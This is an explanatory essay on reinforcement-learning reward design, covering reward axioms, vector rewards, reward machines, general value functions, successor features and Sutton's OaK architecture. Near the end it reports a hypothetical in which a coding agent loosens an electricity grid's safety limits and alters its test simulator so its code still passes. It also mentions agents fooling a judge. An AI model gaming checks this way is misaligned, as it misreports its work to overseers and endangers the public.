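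- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four axioms are enough to give every history a number, its utility, such that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility. An agent could then receive the change in utility at each step as its reward. Calculating that change might require the agent's whole history, but the fifth axiom ensures that the latest step is enough.

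The fifth axiom has to describe the strength of a preference without using numbers for utility, and it does so with gambles. For a first step t and any prospects A and B, it requires the goal to be indifferent between these two:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A

When γ is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone wins or loses a chess match, and she has to take a short walk before one of the two outcomes. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between walking before a win and walking before a loss.

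Suppose γ is 0.9, A is food worth 1, B is no food, and t is a step along the corridor that brings no reward. The first gamble offers food after that step, worth 0.9, with probability 1/1.9. The second offers immediate food, worth 1, with probability 0.9/1.9, so both gambles are worth about 0.47.

The coffee task violates this axiom. After tea in the morning, the owner prefers coffee in the evening, but after coffee in the morning she prefers tea. Multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken it or remove it, but can't reverse it. (The factor may differ from one kind of step to another, so the theorem covers more than a constant discount.)

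### Goals that break the other axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or are equally good. They point to philosophers who consider some values, such as happiness and justice, impossible to compare. A scalar reward builds in completeness, whereas a vector reward can record that one outcome has more happiness and the other more justice without ranking them. Abel and colleagues don't reject scalar rewards on these grounds, but they want designers to know what they are assuming when they write one.

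An agent that has to act will still choose one of the two outcomes. The vector lets someone make that choice later, when she knows more about the circumstances.

Limits on an average can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as it can while averaging no more than 10 units of energy per trip. It can make ordinary trips, fast trips, or slow trips that earn 5 and use 4 units of energy.

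| Plan | Average earnings | Average energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Fast trips | 10 | 12 | No |
| Half ordinary, half slow | 5.5 | 7 | Yes |
| Half fast, half slow | 7.5 | 8 | Yes |

The taxi company prefers all its trips to be ordinary rather than fast, but when half the trips are slow, it prefers the other half to be fast. This reversal violates independence, so no scalar reward ranks all four plans correctly. A vector reward with separate numbers for earnings and energy ranks them correctly if the agent also knows the limit.

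Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose the designer of a medicine-delivery robot wants the highest possible chance of delivery and cares about speed only when choosing between equally reliable routes. This goal is lexicographic, meaning that it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

A scalar reward could give 1 for delivery and subtract 0.001 for each minute. But if a more reliable route raises the chance of delivery by 0.01 and takes 20 minutes longer, taking it adds 0.01 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.02, so the robot picks the less reliable route. A penalty of 0.0001 per minute fixes this case, but fails if the more reliable route raises the chance by only 0.001. Any penalty above zero fails for some pair of routes, and with no penalty the robot has no reason to hurry.

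*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a result that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, the other axioms for choice under uncertainty still give every outcome a utility, but the utility is a vector. These vectors are compared lexicographically, so a later component matters only when all earlier ones are tied. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that collect rewards step by step. It also describes when two components are needed, which is when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every prospect that avoids it.

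Here a vector reward can express a strict priority that a scalar can't. This matters less in a known environment with a finite number of routes, because there is a smallest difference in reliability between routes, and the designer can choose a time penalty too small to outweigh it. Few designers want a truly strict priority anyway, since it would make the medicine robot spend an extra year on the road to raise its chance of delivery by one in a billion.

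### Food and water for a camp

*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that conflicting objectives are normal. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a kitchen robot's reward might measure healthy eating, positive feedback from its user, or the user's endorphin levels. These can conflict, and a scalar reward must either measure one of them or combine them. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent a weighted combination, but *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that a weighted sum misses some of the best compromises.

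Suppose a robot makes one trip a day for a remote camp. It can bring 10 crates of food, 10 crates of water, or 4 of each, and nothing can be stored overnight. The designer multiplies the food by one weight and the water by another, with the weights adding up to 1.

| Trip | Food | Water | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
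| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Water only | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

The camp needs both, so it needs the mixed trip. But no choice of weights gives that trip the highest score, because it always scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5.

The designer can fix this with a different formula. Rewarding the robot for the smaller of the two supplies gives 0 for food only, 4 for both, and 0 for water only. This reward is still a single number, so the argument works against fixed weights but not against every scalar reward. If the robot brought one crate at a time, the value of the next crate would depend on what it had already brought that day. The designer could then reward each rise in the smaller total, as long as the robot could observe both totals.

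### When the weights change

Changing preferences give a stronger reason to keep the parts of a reward separate, although that reason concerns learning.

Suppose the camp has its own well at first, so the designer uses weights of 0.7 for food and 0.3 for water. After trying every trip, a robot that learns from the weighted sum has Q-values of 7 for bringing only food, 4 for bringing both, and 3 for bringing only water, so it brings only food every day. Then the well runs dry, and the designer changes the weights to 0.2 for food and 0.8 for water.

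With a step size of 0.5, the robot's value for food trips falls from 7 to 4.5 after one trip and to 3.25 after two. It now chooses the mixed trip, which has a value of 4 and earns 4. Its value for water trips is still 3, although they now earn 8, so it will never try one again unless it sometimes acts at random.

A robot that stored the amounts separately would remember that water trips bring (0, 10). Given the new weights, it could recalculate all three values and fetch water the next day, without any new experience.

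*Scalar reward is not enough* calls the general approach multi-policy learning. The agent follows the best policy for its present preferences while also learning policies for preferences it may have later. The paper argues that this matters particularly in lifelong learning, where goals are likely to change. It relies on earlier studies and has no experiment of its own.

Storing vectors is not always enough when a decision has several steps. Suppose a road leads to a junction with food on one side and water on the other, and the robot has always turned towards the food. Its record for the road is (10, 0), which includes the food it collected but not the water it could have reached. To fetch water, the robot must either have learned a policy for that too or be able to plan a new route. (Successor features, a related method, face a similar difficulty.) If the camp starts to need medicine, a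 record of food and water won't help the robot find it.

The robot could also get the separate numbers from its own observations instead of the reward. It can see what is in its crates, so it could keep a record of food and water and use it when the weights change. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that an agent with a scalar reward might develop separate internal signals, as animals have, but considers it more practical for designers to build them in.

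### A reward with a memory

An agent that has to do things in a certain order needs another kind of structure. Suppose home is in cell 0 of the corridor, food is in cell 4, and the agent should repeatedly fetch food and carry it home. In cell 2, it should go right if it is looking for food and left if it is carrying some. A reward based only on the agent's cell is the same in both cases.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop a format that they first proposed in 2018, and from which Li borrowed the idea of reward states. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Each state records how far the agent has got with its task. The rules respond to events in the environment, and each one also specifies a reward. The machine for fetching food has two states:

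| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Agent reaches the food | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Agent reaches home | Looking | +1 |
| Either | Anything else | No change | 0 |

The machine starts in "looking", so an agent that reaches home without food gets nothing. A separate program, called a labelling function, detects the events. The agent observes both its cell and the machine's state, so its Q-table has 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 entries.

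The reward is a single number at each step. The machine only adds the memory that makes the reward Markov, just as remembering the morning's drink did for the coffee robot. That memory is finite, so the machine can't express a goal that depends on an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place.

### Learning the way home before finding the food

Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since a programmer normally writes it. An agent that can read the reward machine can use each step of experience to learn about every stage of the task.

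Suppose the agent hasn't found any food and steps left from cell 1 to cell 0. It gets no reward because the machine is in "looking". But it can look up the reward the same step would have earned in "carrying", which is +1. With a step size of 0.5, it raises its Q-value from 0 to 0.5 for going left from cell 1 while carrying food.

If the agent later steps left from cell 2 to cell 1, it raises the matching entry for cell 2 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. So it starts to learn the way home before it has anything to carry there. An agent that only corrected entries for the machine's actual state would learn nothing from these steps.

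De Asis and colleagues used the same idea when they corrected a table for every possible number of remaining steps. The idea works because moving left from cell 1 leads to cell 0 in either stage. If carrying food made the agent slip, for example, it would have to learn the two stages separately. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning keeps its usual convergence guarantee with this method.

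They also describe a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each move between machine states, plus a higher-level policy that chooses which move to attempt next. This gives the agent frequent small goals, but each policy is learned without regard to the moves that come after it. An agent sent to get coffee and deliver it to an office learns to use the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

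A reward machine can also supply hints automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate a value for each machine state and use these values for potential-based shaping. The hints helped Q-learning in grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous movement. They also had a flaw like the one in the lava task. In one example, the agent got an extra reward of 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, because that ended the run.

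### Running laps

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on a harder problem, using a simulated robot shaped like a cheetah, with six joints to control. In the first task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. It earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap and received a small penalty for using a lot of force. In the second task, it had to reach a distant point as soon as possible, with four markers along the way. It earned 1,000 for reaching the point and nothing for passing the markers.

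| Learning method | Running laps | Reaching the distant point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner that observes the machine's state | No better than random | Difficult, because rewards were so rare |
| One experience trains every stage | About 9 laps | 120 steps in some runs, but unreliable |
| Separate policy for each stage | About 6 laps | Under 90 steps |

The results are for 20 runs of each task, although the ordinary learner's score for laps comes from a longer test of 30 million steps. In that test, the ordinary learner had the same reward function as the others and knew which stage it was in, so the advantage came from using the rule behind the reward, not from a different goal. This is good evidence that an agent can learn much more from a scalar reward if it knows how the reward works.

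While running laps, a robot heading for one end sometimes reached the other by accident, and that counted as a success for another stage. In the second task, imagining a later stage brought a reward only if the robot had reached the distant point. The separate policies did better in the second task because each marker gave them something to aim for. They did worse at running laps because they ran at full speed to each end and overshot, while the method that shared experience learned to slow down before turning.

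Both methods need more computation per step than ordinary learning because they make several corrections where an ordinary learner makes one. But they need fewer steps in the environment, which matters more for an agent with one life.

### Getting a language model to write the machine

Someone has to design the reward machine and the program that detects events. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, for both. From a description of the task, it wrote the machine, the code for detecting each event, and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent received each instruction as a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it could reuse what it had learned when a similar instruction came up in another task.

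In a Minecraft-like world, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. An ordinary agent, rewarded only for the diamond, made almost no progress. The agent with the machine consistently completed the whole sequence. It also solved three hard key-and-door puzzles on which all the comparison methods failed. These results are averages over only three runs.

Unlike the ordinary learner in the cheetah experiment, the ordinary agent here received fewer rewards than the agent with the machine, because the machine also rewarded intermediate steps. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-4o's knowledge of how to get a diamond. A further test separated the effects of the machine's extra rewards and its instructions. An agent learning up to ten tasks at once needed both. With the rewards alone, it struggled because it didn't know which stage it was in.

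The agent could also complete a new task without further training if the task's stages resembled ones it had already learned. A reward machine can therefore help an agent reuse what it learned from one task in another with a different overall goal.

Detecting events is still a weak point. If the program wrongly reports that the agent has reached the food, the machine switches to "carrying" and the agent earns +1 for going home empty-handed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) covers settings where such errors can occur, and *RM-VLM* (2026) connects reward machines based on written descriptions to what the agent sees.

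Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that users normally have to write a new labelling function for each environment and task. Their machines instead apply formulas directly to the agent's observations. For example, the corridor machine could switch to "carrying" when the cell number equals 4. In their tests, these machines matched the results of existing reward machines and beat ordinary reinforcement learning. But the formula still has to refer to something in the observations, which is much easier when the agent observes a cell number than when it observes a camera image.

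## Can knowledge be learned through signals separate from the goal?

A reward machine helps an agent that already has a task, but animals can learn useful things before they need them. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with many junctions. Some rats found food at the end from the first day. Others found none until the eleventh day, and took many more wrong turns up to then. The day after they first found food, they made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found it from the start.

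Psychologists call this latent learning. Meinert and colleagues point out that the rats' knowledge of the maze couldn't be detected until there was food to look for, and even then only by comparing them with other rats. The rats had clearly learned much more than their behaviour showed, though the experiment doesn't prove that they learned without any reward, because getting out of the maze may have been mildly rewarding.

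Q-learning can't reproduce this, because its table of values stays at zero until the agent finds food. Suppose instead that an agent explores the corridor before there is any food and records where each step takes it. By the time it first reaches cell 4, it must have stepped right from every other cell, so its record covers the whole route. If food then appears in cell 4 and the agent eats it once, it can calculate the value of every cell without taking another step.

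This agent learns from the difference between what it expected to observe and what it observed. That difference is a knowledge signal, which gives an agent information about the world but not about what anyone wants.

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton whether learning from reward could supply all the knowledge a person picks up in a new job. Sutton answered much as Silver and colleagues had, that an agent learns from all its data, not only from reward. He described an agent as having a policy, a value function, a way of working out its state from what it perceives, and a transition model, which holds its beliefs about what its actions lead to. The transition model must also predict reward, but that is a small part of it, and the agent learns the rest by acting and seeing what happens.

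### Predicting something other than reward

A value function predicts future reward. A general value function predicts the future total of any quantity the agent can measure. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by making three changes to an ordinary value function:

- Any measured quantity c, which they call the cumulant, can take the place of the reward.
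- The sum can stop before the run ends, with a probability that depends on the agent's state.
- When the sum stops, it can include a final value z, which also depends on the state.

If the sum stops at step K, the general value function for a starting state s is

v(s) = E[ c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γ^(K−1) c(S_K) + γ^(K−1) z(S_K) | S₀ = s ].

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through if it follows some particular policy.

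For example, a robot could predict how much battery charge it would use if it drove forward until it touched something. The policy is to drive forward, the cumulant is the charge used at each step, the sum stops on contact, and z is 0. Suppose the robot predicts that it will use 6 units. It drives one step, uses 1 unit, and now predicts 7 more. Ignoring discounting, its new estimate for the starting position is 1 + 7 = 8, so the error is 2. With a step size of 0.5, it raises its prediction for that position from 6 to 7.

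This is almost the same correction as in Q-learning, but the error doesn't indicate whether using charge is good or bad. A robot can use the prediction whether its goal is to save its battery or to drain it for a test.

A general value function can also define a problem for the agent to solve. If the cumulant is −1 at every step and the sum can stop only at the charger, the policy with the highest total takes the shortest route to the charger. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the cumulant is the reward and the agent can't choose to stop.

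### A robot that learned many things at once

General value functions come from work on robots by Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), who wanted to learn general knowledge from a robot's stream of sensations and movements. Their system, *Horde*, consists of many small learners called demons. Each demon learns the answer to one question about the world, and its policy, cumulant and stopping rule can be unrelated to the robot's main task.

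Researchers at the University of Alberta ran Horde on a mobile robot called the Critterbot, where it learned a variety of predictions and behaviours in real time. The demons learned off-policy, so they could learn about one way of behaving while the robot behaved in another. If a wandering robot drives forward for a second, a demon that predicts the results of driving forward can learn from that second, and another demon can learn from the robot's next left turn.

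White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that a robot had learned thousands of predictions accurately in real time, though only about one policy. They then turned to learning about many policies at once.

A robot that makes a thousand predictions gets a thousand errors to learn from at every step, even if its reward is always 0. The errors overlap a great deal because they all come from the same few sensors, but they still give the robot far more to learn from than a sparse reward does. Horde left open whether the predictions were useful. Meinert and colleagues note that people chose what the robot predicted, and that nobody showed the predictions helping it with a later goal.

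### Changing the goal without relearning

Successor features turn predictions into values by simple arithmetic. André Barreto and others developed the method from an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. The agent measures several features at each step, such as the food and water it gets, and the reward has to be a weighted sum of them:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the amounts of food and water, and the weights w₁ and w₂ express the goal. Because the return is a sum of rewards, the agent can add up the features first and apply the weights afterwards:

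Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a)

The successor features ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the discounted totals of food and water that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. Each is a general value function whose cumulant is a feature.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and has learned what to expect on each side:

| Direction | Expected food | Expected water | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (0.1, 1) |
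|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.05 |

While only food matters, the agent goes left. When water becomes ten times as important as food, the value of going right is 0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.05, against 0.7 for going left. The agent therefore goes right the first time it reaches the fork after the change, without relearning anything. The camp robot could do the same for single trips, but successor features cover everything that follows a choice.

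The method fails if the new goal isn't a weighted sum of the features, such as when the camp needs medicine, or needs both food and water on the same day.

The stored predictions are also specific to one policy, like the camp robot's record of the road to the junction. Suppose there is a spring beyond the food on the left, and going on to it would bring a total of 1 unit of food and 3 of water, worth 3.1 with the new weights. An agent that has always stopped at the food still goes right and gets 2.05, because its prediction for going left doesn't include the spring's water.

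An agent can reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. It values each action at the highest value any of those policies would give, and so performs at least as well as every stored policy. If one of them had gone on to the spring, the agent would now choose left. But it can't use a route that none of them took. And if a rockfall blocks the left path, all the totals that depended on that path are wrong, whereas an agent with a transition model could correct its record of one step and plan again.

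An agent can avoid depending on particular features and policies by exploring everything first. Meinert and colleagues cite a theorem by Chi Jin and others that an agent can, without any reward, collect enough data to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward specified later. The theorem applies to worlds small enough to store in a table, with a reset after every episode. An agent with one life in a large world can't visit everything.

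### Problems that the agent sets itself

People chose Horde's questions, and someone usually has to choose the features for successor features. Sutton wants an agent to make these choices itself. In talks in 2025, he presented a proposed design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". It belongs to a wider research programme, *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which rules out special training periods. An agent that learns or plans does so at every time step.

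Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, lists five steps by which the agent forms new concepts:

1. **Feature construction.** The agent makes new features out of what it already perceives. One might be "standing in a doorway".
2. **Subtask.** It picks a promising feature and sets itself the problem of getting to a place where that feature is high.
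3. **Option.** It learns a solution to this problem. The solution is called an option, and consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop.
4. **Model.** It learns to predict what the option leads to, including where it will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. **Planning.** It uses these predictions to plan with whole options as well as single actions.

These steps are meant to run in parallel throughout the agent's life, with new features building on older ones. Sutton illustrated the idea in a May 2026 lecture at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He suggested that the baby was setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to make the same sound again.

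The long corridor shows why options are useful for planning. With the food in cell 40, an agent that plans with single steps has to carry the value of the food back through 40 cells. If it has learned the option "go right until there is food" and a model of that option, it needs only one prediction, that from cell 0 it will reach the food on the 40th step. The food is then worth 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, from cell 0.

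### Whether subproblems should ignore the reward

In a 2022 paper covering the last four of OaK's steps, Sutton, Machado and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't learn its options from a signal completely separate from the goal. In one example, an agent has to get from one room to another through a gap in the wall. It gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step it takes in an area between the start and the gap. The best route goes around this area and takes 18 steps.

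Suppose the agent sets itself the subproblem of reaching the gap. If it looks only for the shortest path, it learns an option that goes straight through the area that reduces its reward. Sutton and colleagues instead have it collect the ordinary reward on the way, plus a bonus for stopping at the gap, so it learns to go around that area. With this second option added to its planning, the agent found the best policy much faster than with single steps alone. Adding the shortest-path option made planning slower than having no option at all, perhaps because the agent had one more possibility to consider each time and rarely had reason to use it.

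The bonus depends on the highest value the feature has had. Suppose the agent currently estimates the weight of "being at the well" as 0.2, but the weight has been as high as 1 in dry weather. The subproblem uses the weight of 1, so stopping at the well earns a bonus of 0.8 beyond its present value. The agent can therefore learn a good route to the well before it next needs the water. If the well's value never changed, the agent could learn it once and would gain nothing from a subproblem.

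OaK therefore keeps a single scalar reward for the goal, while the agent makes its own bonuses for its subproblems and learns its models from prediction errors. The bonuses affect how the agent learns an option, but when it plans, it values the option only by the main reward that option leads to. In other designs, a subgoal can become an end in itself.

This does tie some of the agent's skills to its present goal. If the penalized area became harmless, the option of going round it would waste time, and the previously useless shortest-path option would be better. The record of where each step leads would still be correct.

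### How far OaK has been built

The experiments in the 2022 paper used small simulated worlds. The agent worked through the steps one after another instead of all at once, and in the two-room example the researchers gave it accurate models instead of making it learn them. The results are reasonable evidence that well-chosen subproblems can speed up planning, but they don't show that an agent can find good ones in a complicated world.

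At MIT, Sutton said he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because neural networks can't yet keep learning reliably. They may forget old knowledge when they learn something new, or gradually lose the ability to learn. Researchers also lack a good way to generate new features from old ones.

Sutton has proposed remedies for both failures. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of another of his talks, describes a network in which every adjustable weight would have its own learned step size. A weight that stores something long established could then have a step size near zero, so one surprising observation would hardly change it. To keep the network able to learn, a method called continual backprop regularly adds new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows whether they are useful.

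In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to pursue these ideas at their own company, Oak Lab. The company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Their long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* compares to the power of a few lightbulbs. Javed accepts that this is impossible with current technology, since storing the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

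In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the investor's website, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". That is a prediction until someone shows a large network learning this way for a long time. He also says that nobody has had an agent learn a model and then plan with it. Javed immediately qualifies this to mean a model built on concepts the agent discovered for itself. The qualification is needed because Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, learned models of small mazes and planned with them, and MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of a game and uses it to search for good moves.

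### The case of language models

Language models are the largest existing example of learning from a knowledge signal before training on a goal. Pass/fail training works on them in large part because of what they have already learned by predicting text.

Patel put a similar point to Sutton, who rejected it. Sutton argued that such a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal that could make one answer right and another wrong. The first objection seems too strong. Text often describes what happened next, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of the world, even if that knowledge is second-hand.

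His other complaint, that the models usually stop learning when people start to use them, is harder to answer. It means an assistant can't build up lasting knowledge of one person's work by changing its weights. Javed mentions the programming tool Cursor as a partial exception, because its makers keep updating some of its models with data from many users, but these updates don't let one user teach something to her own copy.

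### What would count as evidence

Meinert and colleagues include "reward-independent learning and transfer" among ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout its life. The agent has to learn something without relying on the reward that later makes it useful, and then use what it learned. It may receive other rewards in the meantime. For example, an agent looking for food can learn where the well is, as long as no reward depends on the well yet. Curiosity bonuses also count as independent in this sense, even though the agent receives them as rewards.

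An agent that improves quickly after a new reward appears may just be a fast learner, so the experiment needs a comparison like Tolman's. Suppose two identical agents both become thirsty, but only one has passed the well before. If that one finds water sooner, its earlier experience must have helped. Meinert and colleagues also want the need to arise during the agent's ordinary life, without a reset or an announcement that the time for exploring is over. The experimenters should also state which rewards the agent was receiving earlier and how much the designer built in.

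They measure a range of existing work against this standard, including successor features and three systems that fall short of it in very different ways. Plan2Explore learns a model by seeking out situations where several versions of the model disagree. DIAYN learns a set of skills that lead to recognisably different places. Continual-Dreamer combines Plan2Explore's kind of curiosity with selected memories of earlier tasks.

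| Method | What the evidence lacks |
|---|---|
| Successor features | In Barreto's experiments, the features were given in advance or came from earlier tasks with rewards |
| Plan2Explore | Exploration is a separate phase, and the new reward comes only afterwards |
| DIAYN | The designer fixes the number of skills in advance, and in some experiments the skills favoured features the designer had picked |
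| Continual-Dreamer | The world resets, and nobody tested whether what the agent had learned from curiosity helped it later |

Meinert and colleagues find good evidence for each ability separately, especially in experiments with one phase for exploring and another for reward. They find no evidence of a single agent that keeps learning without the relevant reward, retains what it learned with limited memory, and then uses it when an unannounced need arises. Rats come closer to this than any of the machines, although Tolman and Honzik returned their rats to the start of the maze every day.

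### Which facts are worth learning

An agent that learns only what its present reward requires has a simple rule for what to ignore. Without that rule, it could use time and memory to predict an endless number of facts, such as the temperature of each floor tile, the number of leaves on a tree, or the next flicker of a lamp.

One possible signal is the agent's own progress at prediction. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others reward an agent for the fall in its prediction error, so it stops getting rewarded for things it already knows and gets no reward for things it can't learn. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops a related measure called interactivity. The practical version compares the agent with one that has stopped learning. If the frozen agent's average prediction error would be 0.8 and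 the learning agent's is 0.3, the score is 0.5. A blank wall scores 0 because both agents predict it perfectly, and a noisy television also scores 0 because learning doesn't help predict it.

To maintain its score, the agent has to keep moving on to things it can't yet predict. In tests, deep nonlinear networks, the kind most systems use, struggled to do this. Simpler linear networks did better, and improved as they got larger.

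But what an agent can learn may not be useful to it. An agent could score well for its whole life by mastering one number puzzle after another without ever learning where the water is.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose that an agent should keep the knowledge it can most easily adapt. In Minecraft, for instance, an agent that knows how to build with different materials is better prepared for a move to the desert than one that has perfected a wooden fortress for the forest. They imagine the agent trying out changes to its library of knowledge, and score the library by

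I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω).

Here Z is the current library, ω is a series of changes, and Z′ is the library that results. Suppose there are four possible changes, all equally likely. If each reliably produces a different library, the score is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each produces one of the four libraries at random, the score is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The score is therefore higher for knowledge that the agent can turn into many different things in a controlled way.

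This is a proposal without an experiment, and it still relies partly on the goal. The main example is an agent that learns short programs for playing melodies. A new program becomes a candidate for the library only after it has helped with some task, so the selection depends partly on the tasks the agent has already met.

OaK depends on the past in a similar way. A feature that has always had a weight of zero earns no bonus, however useful it may turn out to be. If nobody at the camp has ever needed medicine, the robot has no reason to make finding it a subproblem. Sutton told Patel that an agent's reward should also include something for understanding its environment better, which would encourage the robot to look around more widely, though it would still have to decide where to look.

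No general measure of learning can determine which facts an agent should remember without some assumption about its future goals. Suppose an agent can remember ten of the 1,000 facts in its world, and its next goal will depend on one of the 1,000. If all the facts are equally likely to matter, the agent has a 1% chance of knowing the right one, whichever ten it remembers. If instead there is a 90% chance that the goal will depend on one of 20 facts about food and water, each equally likely, remembering ten of those raises the agent's chance to 45%.

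The agent can estimate some of these probabilities from its past goals. At the start of its life it has none, so its first guess about what will matter has to come from its designer or from evolution.

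## What do richer signals cost the person who specifies the goal?

A designer can give an agent a first guess about what will matter through a hint in the reward, an extra reward component, a list of things to predict or a written comment, but any of these can be wrong. A plain reward of +1 for food leaves much less room for error, although the agent may never find the food.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

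Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, as the circling bicycle and boat did. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine a more worrying case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to prevent shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

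In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with reward during training. If the food is always at the right-hand end of a corridor, an agent that heads for the food earns the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. Varying the coin's position during training would help, but changing the reward would not, because it was already correct.

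These mistakes can enter each design in a different place:

| Design | What the designer must know | What someone can inspect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for success | How to recognise success | The rule for success | The rule leaves out something important |
| Separate guiding reward | How this agent learns, and for how long | Both reward functions | The agent serves the guiding reward at the objective's expense |
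| Several parts | Every objective, and how to trade them off | How much of each part the agent expects | A part is missing, has the wrong weight, or stops measuring what it used to |
| Separately learned knowledge | What is worth predicting | Whether the predictions come true | False predictions lead to bad plans for a good goal |
| Written feedback | How to judge an attempt and explain the verdict | The comments | The agent misreads the comments or fools the judge |

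Goal misgeneralisation can affect all five.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Most designers seem to find their rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had adjusted it by hand until the agent behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten papers gave a thorough account of its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

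Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. They used the grid in which an agent has to drink before it can eat, with a reset every 200 steps. The designer wants to maximize the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

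Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate. Then they changed the discount factor, γ, or the step size and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for two unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function kept agents from hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps when γ was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since each ranking used only ten agents per reward function, but the difference for this one function persisted in 1,000 further runs.

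Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tried 107 human-written reward functions with four algorithms. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.25. With one reward function, agents using the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million, while agents using A2C averaged 107. In 30 more runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as expected for a pair picked because it was extreme, but remained large.

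Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it suits the particular learner the designer tested it on. Overfitting follows from the optimal reward problem, in which the best guiding reward depends on the learner. It also affects comparisons between algorithms. If a researcher tunes a reward using her own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the comparison is unfair to the rival.

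The human-written reward functions came from a second study. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added hints.

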